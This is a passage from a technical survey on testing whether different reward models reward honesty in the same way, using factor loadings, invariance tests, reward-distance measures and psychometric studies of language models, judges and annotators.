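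The effective number of models is even smaller when the models are related. If the errors of ten models all correlate at 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent models. Training more reward models from the same base model on similar data would mostly add near copies.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) is the closest published work to design B. Land and Bikel fitted an item response model to 114 models' answers to questions from seven benchmarks, four of which test preferences between responses. To limit dependence between models, they kept no two whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. But only six of the models were reward models, and each item had the same parameters for every model. A test for DIF would let those parameters differ between base-model families.

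Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability separately on each part of the benchmarks. Reward models did better than their own average on preference items and worse on factual multiple-choice questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the benchmark labels that their method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them. In a family of five reward models, one model like this could make many items look biased when they are not.

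Design A is therefore the better one to run first. It cannot show whether base-model families differ in general, but controlled training is a more direct way to study that. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on identical data and found lasting differences.

### What a loading means

Let $r_{ijg}$ be the score that reward model $g$ gives to responder $i$'s answer to prompt $j$. The factor model becomes

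$$r_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

Honesty, $\eta_i$, has no subscript $g$ because it is a property of the responder, not the reward model. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is the extra reward for one more unit of honesty. If one unit is the difference between disclosing half of one's failures and disclosing all of them, a loading of 0.7 on prompts about failed tasks means that disclosing all rather than half raises the reward by 0.7 points.

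The loading also has a meaning inside the network. Suppose that one more unit of honesty on prompt $j$ moves the final hidden state by $d_{jg}$ on average. Since the reward is $w_g \cdot h + b_g$, the loading is

$$\lambda_{jg} = w_g \cdot d_{jg}.$$

In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, the loadings are 0 for the question about running tests and 2 for the question about a source. A loading can be low because honesty barely changes the hidden state, or because it changes the hidden state at right angles to the reward direction. The rewards alone don't show which cause applies.

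To separate how a reward model represents honesty from how it rewards it, the researcher can replace the rewards with probe readings. The researcher trains one honesty probe in each reward model, using texts from a single setting, and records its numerical output for every answer in every setting. If the probe's loading stays high in a setting where the reward's loading is near zero, the reward model represents honesty there but hardly rewards it.

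If both loadings are near zero, the explanation is less clear, because a probe trained in one setting can miss a direction that works in all of them, as Ying and colleagues found. A second probe, trained on the failed setting, would show whether the model represents honesty there in another direction. Training a separate probe for each setting from the start would test only whether each has a usable direction, not whether the settings share one.

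### Which differences are only convention

The arbitrary constant for each prompt, written here as $c(x)$, simply becomes part of the intercept in design A:

$$r_{ijg} + c_g(x_j) = \big(\tau_{jg} + c_g(x_j)\big) + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

Two reward models with identical preferences can therefore have completely different intercepts.

The constant has no effect on the goal of training either, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show. Write $\beta$ for the weight of the KL penalty, since $\lambda$ now stands for loadings. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

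$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $c(x)$ to the rewards multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

A scalar test on raw rewards is therefore meaningless unless someone compares rewards across prompts, for example by keeping every training example that scores above 3.

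For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the reward for a fixed reference answer, or preferably the average reward for several, from the reward for each responder's answer. This cancels the constant $c(x)$, which makes the intercepts meaningful. The new intercept is how much more reward an answer with $\eta = 0$ is expected to get than the reference. If the reference has the same honesty and a similar style, the intercept should be close to zero in every reward model, and a large value suggests that the model rewards some other difference between the answers.

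The scale of the reward is also partly a convention. If a developer doubles every reward and also doubles $\beta$, the ratio $r/\beta$ and the optimal policy stay the same. Best-of-N sampling needs no such adjustment, because the same response still ranks highest.

Scale affects the probabilities that a reward model predicts for human choices. Under a logistic formula, doubling a one-point gap between two responses' scores raises the predicted share of choices for the better response from 73% to 88%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons can determine the scale if annotators make errors according to this kind of formula at a known noise level. Comparisons without errors leave the scale undetermined, since an annotator who always prefers the better response doesn't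 show how much better it is. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Real annotators' noise levels are unknown, so small gaps in a reward model's scores may come from inconsistent annotators rather than from annotators who cared less about honesty.

A scale factor is a convention only if it applies to the whole reward. Suppose one reward model rewards honesty twice as much as another does, but both reward correctness, clarity and tone equally. Doubling $\beta$ would halve the influence of all four, so the two models would still not be equivalent. The researcher therefore needs to estimate the scale factor from responses that differ in something other than honesty.

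Automated raters can differ both in how they use a rating scale and in which items they rate higher. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), three language models rated 114 work tasks, and their average ratings were 51.2, 59.0 and 67.9. The two Claude models' ratings correlated at 0.77, but GPT-4o-mini's correlated with theirs at only 0.41 and 0.31. Shifting or rescaling a rater's scores doesn't change how strongly they correlate with another rater's, so recalibration would fix the averages but not the low correlations.

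### An example with four settings

Suppose a researcher runs design A on two invented reward models, A and B, and estimates these loadings.

| Setting | A | B | B, halved | B, rescaled to A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of fact | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.21 |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Feedback on a user's work | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Reports about itself | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
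| Total | 3.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

B has the higher raw total for honesty, but if its rewards for everything are about twice as large as A's, the researcher should halve them before comparing. The first three loadings then match exactly, and the fourth accounts for the whole gap between A's total of 3.4 and B's 2.8. The two models reward honesty equally in three settings, but B gives almost no reward for honest reports about what the system itself has done.

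This difference could be large in training. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and differ by one unit of honesty. With $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy for A produces the more honest answer $e^{1.0/0.25} \approx 55$ times as often as the other on questions of fact, and $e^{0.7/0.25} \approx 16$ times as often in reports about itself. With $\beta = 0.5$, which offsets B's larger scale, the optimal policy for B has the same ratio of 55 on questions of fact, but a ratio of only $e^{0.2/0.5} \approx 1.5$ in reports about itself.

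In the last column of the table, the researcher matches the totals instead, and all four settings seem to differ, with B ahead in three. Both rescaled columns describe the same data, so this is the anchor problem again, with a scale factor in place of a shift. The median of the four ratios (2, 2, 2 and 0.29) is 2, but that is the right factor only if most settings work alike. A factor estimated from ordinary pairs unrelated to honesty is better evidence. If those pairs had gaps of the same size in A and B, the researcher should not halve B's gaps, and should conclude that B rewards honesty twice as much as A in three settings and far less in the fourth.

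Suppose also that the responders' answers in the feedback setting are 120 words longer than the reference answers, regardless of how honest the responder is. A's scores don't depend on length, but B's halved scores rise by 0.5 points per 100 words. B's intercept in the feedback setting is then 0.6, while all the other intercepts are zero.

| Responder's honesty | A's total | B's total without length | B's total with length |
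|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

If the responders' average honesty is 1, both reward models now give the same average total. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that the models reward honesty equally. The factor model estimates loadings and intercepts separately, so it distinguishes the low loading in one setting from the high intercept in another.

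It cannot do so if honest answers are longer. Suppose an honest report about a failed task is 60 words longer for each unit of honesty, because it describes what went wrong. B adds 0.3 points for those words, so its loading rises from 0.1 to 0.4. A brief admission of failure would still add only 0.1. When length depends on honesty, the loading includes the effect of length, and the researcher needs texts of matched length to remove it.

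### Distances between whole reward functions

Reinforcement learning researchers already have distance measures that compare two reward functions while ignoring differences of convention. A 2025 survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends these measures especially for offline evaluation, since they don't require training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best known one, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

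EPIC first removes potential shaping, a change to the reward that never affects which policies are optimal. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state a number and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If a whole response counts as one step and the conversation then ends, shaping reduces to the prompt constant $c(x)$. The natural one-step version of EPIC therefore subtracts the average reward for each prompt. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two reward functions and converts it to a distance:

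$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. It does not depend on the scale of either reward.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, here the reward lost under $R_A$ by using the best policy for $R_B$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

The size of A's rewards is $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$. The constant $K$ depends on the coverage distribution, the collection of cases on which the researcher computes the correlation. $K$ is large if the best policies often produce cases that are rare in that collection.

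STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) converts each reward function to a standard form, divides it by its size and measures the distance between the results. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proved in *STARC* that such distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a large distance guarantees that some policy choice goes badly wrong. They criticise EPIC's bound for covering only optimal policies, a limitation that matters for language models because training seldom reaches the optimum. STARC requires knowing how actions change the environment, which is easy to specify for a single response, where each action appends a token, but much harder for long conversations with users.

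If each token counts as a step, another problem with the standard version of EPIC is that it evaluates rewards on randomly combined states, many of which could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned reward models can give inaccurate values on such unfamiliar inputs. The one-step version avoids this problem for reward models that score finished responses.

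In the four-setting example, suppose that honesty has a variance of 1 among the responders and nothing else affects the rewards. Before the effect of length, the correlation between A and B is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_{jA}\lambda_{jB}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_{jA}^2\;\sum_j \lambda_{jB}^2}} = \frac{2.52}{\sqrt{2.94 \times 2.46}} \approx 0.94,$$

and the distance is 0.18. A third reward model, C, could have exactly A's loadings and also respond slightly to some quality unrelated to honesty. If that response has a standard deviation of 0.32, the distance between A and C is 0.18 too. Yet C rewards honest self-reports fully and B hardly rewards them at all.

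The distance also depends on how common each setting is. If an AI's reports about itself make up 1% of the responses instead of 25%, the distance between A and B falls to 0.03, although B is just as bad at rewarding them. The distance is useful for deciding whether to replace one reward model with another when the mix of prompts is known, but a researcher needs the loadings to find out where two models treat honesty differently.

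Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models by distance and putting more trust in large clusters, because several methods produced similar results. That reasoning is weak for reward models trained from the same base model, because they can share errors as well as correct judgements.

### The steps in order

The full procedure for design A would be as follows.

1. Define honesty in each setting and choose the smallest difference that would matter, before scoring anything. Write varied prompts. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) notes that a second measure adds nothing if it always gives the same result as the first.
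2. Create responders at several levels of honesty, using both system prompts and differently trained checkpoints. Ask people who have not seen the rewards to grade a sample of the answers for honesty.
3. Score every answer and several reference answers with each reward model. Subtract the reference rewards and average the results within each setting.
4. Check each reward model alone. Its scores should be stable when the wording of a prompt changes, and its loadings should be clearly above zero in at least some settings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a similar order for language-model judges, with a test of reliability before any comparison with humans.
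5. Test the configural level. Within each reward model, one latent variable should account for the correlations between settings. Across reward models, the two latent variables should correlate almost perfectly.
6. Estimate the scale factor from pairs that do not concern honesty, and test whether the rescaled loadings are equal. If they are not, find the settings responsible and let their loadings differ.
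7. Compare the intercepts in the settings that pass, and look for differences in length or style that could explain any gap.
8. Repeat the test with new prompts and new responders. Where a loading failed, repeat it with probe readings to see whether the models also represent honesty differently.

If the correlation in step 5 is low, the researcher should stop, because the later steps would compare the loadings of different traits. A failure in step 6 is less serious, since the models remain comparable in the other settings.

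### Where the test can mislead

Design A can produce so much data that trivial differences become statistically significant. Suppose that with 10,000 responders the loadings of two reward models differ by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.005. That is four standard errors from zero, so a conventional test rejects equality. But a difference of 0.02 would have almost no effect on which responses win. Wallin and Huang advise researchers to consider an effect's size and how much it changes predicted responses, as well as its significance.

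Equivalence testing applies this advice. The researcher chooses a margin in advance and concludes that two loadings are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside it. A margin of 0.1 would be reasonable if one point is one unit in the Bradley–Terry formula, because an extra 0.1 raises an even preference to only 52.5%. The interval in the example runs from 0.012 to 0.028, so the loadings are equivalent. In a small study with the same difference and a standard error of 0.08, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.15. A conventional test would find no significant difference, but the researcher could not conclude that the loadings are equivalent.

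Equal loadings are also uninformative if they are all zero. Two reward models whose scores don't depend on honesty at all would pass a test of metric invariance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the same point about language-model judges. A judge's scores can stay exactly the same when irrelevant features change, but also fail to change when the quality it is meant to judge does. The paper therefore requires measuring both stability and responsiveness on the same judge. An invariance study should likewise report the size of the loadings along with the test of whether they are equal.

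A harder problem is that the latent variable may not be honesty. The factor model finds whatever makes some responders score higher than others across settings. System prompts that tell a model to deceive may also make it curt or hostile, and the loadings would then partly measure the reward for politeness. Human grades of honesty help, but they can't separate two traits that always occur together, so the researcher also needs responders that are honest but rude, or dishonest but polite. If the rewards follow politeness in these cases, the latent variable is closer to politeness than to honesty.

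Style can distort the comparison even when the latent variable is right. Responders may differ in the length, formatting or dialect of their responses, and the reward models may treat these features differently. *Rejected Dialects*, for instance, examines biases against African American Language in reward models.

One way to isolate an attribute is to have a language model rewrite each response so that only that attribute changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that such rewrites also change other things, and corrected for this by rewriting twice. It compares the first rewrite with a second one that restores the original attribute, so unintended changes that affect both rewrites equally cancel out. The average difference in reward estimates the attribute's causal effect, which is close to a loading when the attribute is either present or absent.

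A test of the method used film reviews, with "starts with a vowel" as an attribute that should have no effect on the score. One review started with a vowel, contained many typos and scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed the opening vowel but also corrected the typos, and it scored −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the corrections and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero.

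The correction can change a comparison between reward models. NCSOFT's developers designed it to reduce several biases in another model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, including a preference for length. Simple averages over longer and shorter responses suggested a large improvement, but double rewriting suggested a smaller one. Double rewriting also suggested that NCSOFT may penalise complexity.

Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and affect the reward independently of the attribute. The first condition is doubtful for honesty, because turning a lie into an admission usually adds an explanation and turning it back removes the explanation. Length then changes with honesty, and its effect on the reward does not cancel out. Telling the rewriter to keep the word count fixed would control for length, but an admission may still sound more apologetic than the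 lie it replaces.

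## Psychometric tests of language models, automated judges and human raters

Researchers have run parts of an invariance test on language models that answer questionnaires, on language models that grade texts, and on the people who label training data. None of these studies tested reward models. Language models describe themselves when they answer a questionnaire, whereas reward models only score answers, so the questionnaire studies are useful here mainly for showing the mistakes researchers can make when they test machines with tools made for people.

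### Personality questionnaires

The Big Five is a standard model of human personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a 60-item Big Five questionnaire measures the same thing in language models as in people. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered as 100 different personas, because its answers varied too little without them.

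The factor model must fit each group separately before a multi-group analysis. Sühr and colleagues required a CFI of at least 0.95. The table shows the CFI for three versions of the model when the prompt included the earlier questions and answers.

| Source of answers | One factor per trait | Three sub-scales per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
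| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

No language model's answers came near 0.95 in any version, so Sühr and colleagues could not go on to a multi-group analysis and in effect stopped at the configural level.

People's answers also fell short of 0.95, and GPT-4's fit about as well as theirs with one factor per trait. Splitting each trait into three parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, improved the fit for people but worsened it for GPT-4. When the questionnaire's designers added a factor for the general habit of agreeing, human answers reached or nearly reached an acceptable fit. Estimation of that version never converged for the language models.

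A researcher who checked only reliability would have missed the problem. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items on a scale correlate with one another, averaged 0.94 for Llama 2, 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people. Researchers usually accept values above 0.7.

In a 2026 position paper, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare how a single item loads in humans and in GPT-4. The item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a human sample, its standardised loading on openness is 0.60, so openness explains 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading is 0.25, so openness explains 6%. The item loads almost as heavily on neuroticism in GPT-4, at 0.24. They conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

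This comparison is weaker evidence against metric invariance than it looks, because a standardised loading also depends on how much the respondents differ. Suppose the item works identically in both groups, with an unstandardised loading of 1 and an error variance of 1.78. If openness has a standard deviation of $s$, the standardised loading is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1.78}}.$$

The loading equals 0.60 when $s = 1$ and 0.25 when $s = 0.34$. The 100 runs used the same model and instructions, so they differed only through random sampling and probably varied much less than people do. Eighteen of the 60 items got the same answer in every run. Openness clearly explains little of the variation between GPT-4's runs, but an invariant item could produce both loadings. Design A avoids this problem because every reward model scores the same responders.

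### Response bias

A respondent who agrees with everything can look consistent on a questionnaire whose items are all scored in the same direction. Questionnaires therefore often include reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such items to separate traits from response habits in 56 language models. Their model of respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ is

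$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait and $b_i$ is the response bias. The key $k_j$ is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The average answer is then $\theta_i + b_i$ on forward items and $2m - \theta_i + b_i$ on reverse items.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worried person might average 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items, which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias score of 0. A language model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias score of 1.

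Across respondents, the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so their correlation $\rho$ is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The share of the differences due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$. The table gives the range across the Big Five traits on a 300-item questionnaire.

| | 56 language models | 20,993 people |
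|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages | 0.61 to 0.81 | −0.82 to −0.69 |
| Share of differences due to response bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than people overall.

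The bias also explains why language models can seem reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments, including behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries. On instruments where nearly all items were scored in the same direction, alpha for the language models was between 0.85 and 0.96. Where forward and reverse-scored items were balanced, the average correlation between items was about zero. Across the instruments, the share of reverse-scored items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items for language models, compared with −0.41 for people.

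The 81–90% figure refers to differences between models. If every model were equally conscientious, bias would account for all of those differences, even if each model's conscientiousness were stable. Meyer and colleagues' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale, which is evidence against a strong trait shared by all the models, but they could still share a moderate one.

Answer order and wording also affect how language models answer moral questions. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, concludes that the models' yes-no bias does not come from shifts in moral judgement.

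Reverse-keyed questionnaire items help control for a respondent's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Reward models have comparable biases, such as preferring long answers, although they don't agree or disagree with statements. Making the honest answer the shorter one in half the test pairs would help control for length in the same way.

### Missing traits or bad items

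Poor results on a questionnaire can mean that the models don't differ on the traits it is meant to measure, or that its items don't suit language models. An item about enjoying parties, for example, assumes a body and a social life.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires suited language models. Items adapted for language models could reach an adequate standard, but the original human items did not. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Choosing better items did not restore the trait structure found in humans.

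Zierahn and colleagues also found that instruction tuning shifted base models' scores towards socially desirable traits. This might help explain the merger, since a single tendency to give good impressions would affect several traits at once. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* measures this tendency by comparing a model's latent scores when it is told to answer honestly with its scores when it is told to look good.

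Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) also found one dominant dimension in a broader study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models and scored each model on each questionnaire. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. The questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty, yet 32 of the 45 scores correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

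Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as a model's readiness to claim inner experience. Human raters judged six properties of 289 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to rise with the component, and socially desirable items tended to fall. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the component.

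The six properties did not include the direction of an item's key, so the ratings cannot show how much of the component is the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. Their calculation counts social desirability as part of the trait, because a respondent who wants to look calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and deny worrying. A study could separate this response bias from social desirability by estimating both from the same answers.

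Other results suggest that better items would solve only part of the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents a questionnaire written for language models. The answers formed five factors, but the models' descriptions of themselves still differed from human ratings of their behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models that answered as personas were as reliable on the Big Five as people are, with average alphas between 0.79 and 0.86, but their scores correlated with their behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) studied tests of sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* and also concluded that tests designed for people need to be adapted before they are used on language models.

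Language models can nevertheless reproduce the structure of human personality when they imitate a particular person. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen showed 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and asked for predictions on six others. The correlations between scales in the predictions followed the human pattern but were stronger. A lack of information about how human traits correlate is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on self-description.

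Many of the items are probably unsuitable, and the Big Five do not seem to be the main ways in which language models differ. A model's description of its own honesty would therefore be weak evidence about its conduct, though this doesn't show that the models have no stable dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues explicitly warn against that conclusion. An invariance test for reward models avoids relying on self-descriptions because it uses the scores that training would use.

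### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads a text and a set of instructions and writes down a score. Its task is closer to a reward model's than filling in a questionnaire is. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven such judges with the graded response model, an extension of the item response curve to ratings with several ordered levels. The texts take the place of the people, and four versions of the judge's instructions take the place of the items: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. The probability that text $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ is

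$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the text as the judge perceives it, $\alpha_p$ is the discrimination, and the threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more has a 50% chance. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and the thresholds for scores of 4 and 5 are 0 and 1. A text with $\theta = 0.5$ then has a 73% chance of at least 4 and a 27% chance of a 5, so it has a 46% chance of exactly 4. If typing errors raise the threshold for a 4 to 0.5, the chance of at least 4 falls to 50%, although the text hasn't changed.

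The study required that the spread of quality among texts with the same score vary by less than about 10% across the four versions of the instructions, and that reliability be at least 0.7. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. On helpfulness, using the HelpSteer-2 instructions, only two of the seven judges met both, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. More detailed instructions made scores more stable across versions but did little to improve reliability.

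The study then compared the judges with human raters. For text, the judges' estimates of quality rose with the human scores but at a different rate, which the study interprets as the same concept on a different scale. For images, the estimates sometimes levelled off or fell as human scores rose, which suggests that the judges were assessing something else. The text result resembles a failure of metric invariance, and the image result a failure of configural invariance. The evidence for a shared concept in text is modest, since judges' and humans' ratings of individual texts correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. The study did not test for DIF, which it leaves to future work on biases such as a preference for length.

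#### What reliability statistics measure

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to treating a reliability below 0.7 as proof that a model cannot judge well. The reliability in question is

$$R = \frac{V}{V + E},$$

where $V$ is the variance in estimated quality between texts and $E$ is the average uncertainty of the estimates. With $E = 0.25$, a varied set of texts with $V = 1$ gives a reliability of 0.80. A more uniform set with $V = 0.36$ gives 0.59. The judge would pass on one set and fail on the other with exactly the same precision.

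Zhu demonstrated the problem by having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 180 short science answers against lists of ten required points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a version of alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

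Two other statistics are easy to mistake for the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often decisions would match the answers' true standing on a wider set of possible checklist points. Even for the correct verdicts, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the pass mark.

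Zhu recommends calculating every such statistic on correct labels as well, to see what an error-free judge would score. Error rates against those labels describe the judge more directly. This judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. For reward models, too, error rates and loadings are more informative than reliability.

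#### Cases that people and judges find hard

Language-model judges can agree with people about quality on average and still find different cases hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), eight people and 17 open-weight language models rated each of 1,600 news article summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency means that the source article supports the summary's claims, so it is the criterion closest to honesty.

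Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to the human and machine ratings. In this model, the log odds of a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$ are

$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - s_r - \delta_d - \tau_c,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $s_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of getting a high score on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold between the two scores. The model predicts each rating, and the average size of the prediction errors for a summary on one criterion is its residual hardness. If the predictions for four raters are off by 1, −1, 2 and 0 points, the residual hardness is 1.

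Human and machine estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. When Cong and colleagues used only expert raters and models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. The correlation for hardness may be low partly because averages over a few human ratings are imprecise, which weakens any correlation.

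The differences between criteria are more convincing because each is based on 1,600 summaries. A case counts as hard if its residual hardness is above the median for that group of raters. For consistency, 74.7% of the ratings were hard for the models and 50.8% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Checking claims against a source may be harder for the models, and people may apply varying standards to coherence.

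Residual hardness is related to DIF but is not a test for it. It does not use the sign of each error, so it cannot distinguish a case on which all the models are too lenient from one on which half are too lenient and half too harsh. The average signed error, which acts much like an intercept in design A, would distinguish them.

### Human raters

Reward models learn from human labels, so a lack of invariance can begin with the annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful" in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Their choices will differ even if they agree about which answer is the most informative and which is the most supportive. These differences look like conflicting preferences but come from different interpretations of "helpful".

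Suppose each test pair contains an informative answer and a supportive one. At one company, 60% of annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, the rest take it to mean supportive, and everyone chooses accordingly. A reward model that fits these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula will score the informative answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If only 30% of another company's annotators take the word to mean informative, the gap is $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$. The two reward models then rank the answers in opposite orders, although each correctly predicts what most of its own annotators chose. The gap of 0.41 also looks like a weak preference, even though every annotator chose without hesitation.

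The same can happen with honesty. An annotator who thinks an honest answer must be free of errors will penalise a sincere mistake, but one who thinks honesty only rules out intent to deceive will not. If two reward models learn from different mixtures of these annotators, their loadings on honesty may differ for factual questions but agree for deliberate lies, even if the models share a training method and base model.

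Annotators can interpret the criteria in an unusual way and apply that interpretation consistently, so checking whether they repeat their answers will not reveal the difference. In experiments on two preference datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Unstable answers therefore affect the labels, but removing the annotators who give them would leave in the data those who consistently apply a different interpretation. To find this second group, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest tests for DIF, factor analysis across groups, or asking annotators how they interpret the criteria.

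If annotators disagree because they want different things, a developer might train personalised reward models, but if they interpret the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. These causes can be hard to separate, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support. To investigate, a developer could ask the same annotators which answer is more informative, which is more supportive and which they would rather receive. Agreement on all three would suggest that the word "helpful" caused the original disagreement, while disagreement only on the last would suggest that their preferences differ.

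These tests need several items for each criterion and a record of who gave each label. If developers keep only the majority label for each pair, they can no longer tell whether a narrow majority came from differences in values or in interpretation, and a reward model trained on those labels will treat both the same way.

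## Scores of released reward models on the same texts

Anyone can download several open reward models and compare their scores on the same prompts and answers. Researchers have done this with one-word answers, survey questions, stereotypes and summaries. None of these studies has all three things that an invariance test would also need: several indicators of each concept, a common scale for the scores, and texts for which people have independently established the level of the concept.

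### Every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies, which include word fragments, code and emoji, have about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

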